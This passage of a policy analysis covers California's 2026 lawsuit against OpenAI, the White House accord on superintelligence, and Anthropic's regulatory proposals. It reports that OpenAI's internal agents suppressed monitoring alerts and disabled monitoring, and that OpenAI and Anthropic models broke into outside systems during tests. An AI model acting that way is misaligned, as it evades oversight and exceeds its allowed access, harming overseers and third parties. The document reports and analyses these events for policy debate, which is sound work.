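The state says OpenAI refused to provide details of the other incidents, so it is hard to tell how serious they were. By the state's account, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, though OpenAI may dispute this. A safety framework that promises transparency does little good if the company won't tell the attorney general about its own incidents.

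California also disputes how well the newer safeguards work. OpenAI says the alert about the 20 September breach was reviewed promptly. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that the run then continued for another two hours before reviewers intervened. Both accounts could be true, since reviewers could have looked at the alert promptly but taken a long time to act. But if OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied, two hours was far too long.

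The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This resembles the one kind of incident that SB 53 requires developers to report even if nobody is hurt. Whether OpenAI had to report it would depend on whether the agents used deception and how much the episode increased the risk of catastrophe.

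OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the incident and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. The comparison with other labs is fair, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that Meta has reported a similar problem. These similarities may justify suing other companies too, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

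The state is seeking a court order that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct. It is also seeking penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement to the public as a separate violation. The order would probably matter more than the penalties, because it could set specific requirements for sandboxes and monitoring that a judge would supervise. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on the claims.

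### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it has no legal force.

The accord has some advantages over a state law. It covers companies across the country, and they could sign it without waiting for Congress. It also calls for an outside auditor, which SB 53 does not. The accord has had at least some effect, since OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards it.

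A company can stop complying with the accord whenever it likes. An auditor can report that a company has fallen short, but neither the auditor nor the government can use the accord to make it comply. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, welcomed the accord but said that a single company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company that complies might also fall behind one that doesn't, which was Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause.

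### Amodei's five principles

Amodei had called for compulsory testing before. In June 2026 he proposed that it cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His essay of 30 November went further, with five principles for federal legislation. ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) and InfoCom describe them:

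1. **Risk assessment.** Developers would have to assess the risk whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers including loss of control, and check how well companies protect their technology. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
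3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could verify that safeguards work as the company claims.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. A regulator could extend the wait considerably.
5. **Control over the pace of development.** The law would either limit the computing power available for AI research or block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

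Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod that slows a nuclear reaction. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), he says the wait would keep people involved in development and give them time for more tests and better protection. Unlike the release rules in most company frameworks, the waiting period would apply to internal use, where a misaligned model could most influence its successors.

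For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers the limit on capability because it would reward companies for making models safer, while a limit on computing power would only slow companies down. But safety is harder to measure than computing power. A regulator would need to decide how much monitoring must improve before a model may become more capable, and no company has published a good measure of that for its own use.

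Trump has argued that strict rules could slow American progress and let China catch up. Amodei answers that the United States can protect its lead, and give developers time to be careful, by stopping exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and guarding model weights more closely. If the export controls fail, limits on American companies might still be worth having, but Amodei would need a different argument for them.

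He also wants federal rules to be a minimum, so that states could adopt stricter ones. Companies would remain liable for harm they cause even if they had followed every federal rule and passed the required tests, which would give them a reason to look for dangers that the tests missed.

### Anthropic's earlier draft bill

These principles are much stronger than a draft bill that Anthropic had privately shown to members of Congress in the autumn. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over a billion dollars in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal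 judge in Washington to halt the model, and that no other agency could suspend it.

The draft would have created a system of registered evaluators, who would have to tell the department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. But the draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the laws in New York and Illinois.

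thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that Anthropic offered to give up important state laws in exchange for more transparency but little enforcement. The blogger suspects that the company was more afraid of a government using the rules against Anthropic than of a government unable to enforce them against anyone. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock, whom thezvi quotes, was more favourable. He thought the draft reasonable but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in the summer, on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also saw a possible reason for the weakness: a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a broad power to shut models down.

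Bullock's point applies more strongly to Amodei's November principles, because the power to block training and internal use would let the government stop a company's work before it had a product. Requiring a judge's approval would reduce the danger of abuse but could delay action against a model already causing harm. A law could let the government impose a short emergency halt and require a judge to approve any extension.

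Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the draft did not include everything the company wanted, partly because it was still working out whether and how to turn Amodei's ideas about pacing into law. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes him as saying that any override of state laws should be narrow and that Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states keep an important role. The blogger was not satisfied, arguing that a company that circulates a weak bill gives legislators a starting point for compromise.

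The November principles address part of this criticism by letting states adopt stricter rules. But they are only principles, and much depends on how a bill would define an unacceptable risk or an adequate improvement in safety.
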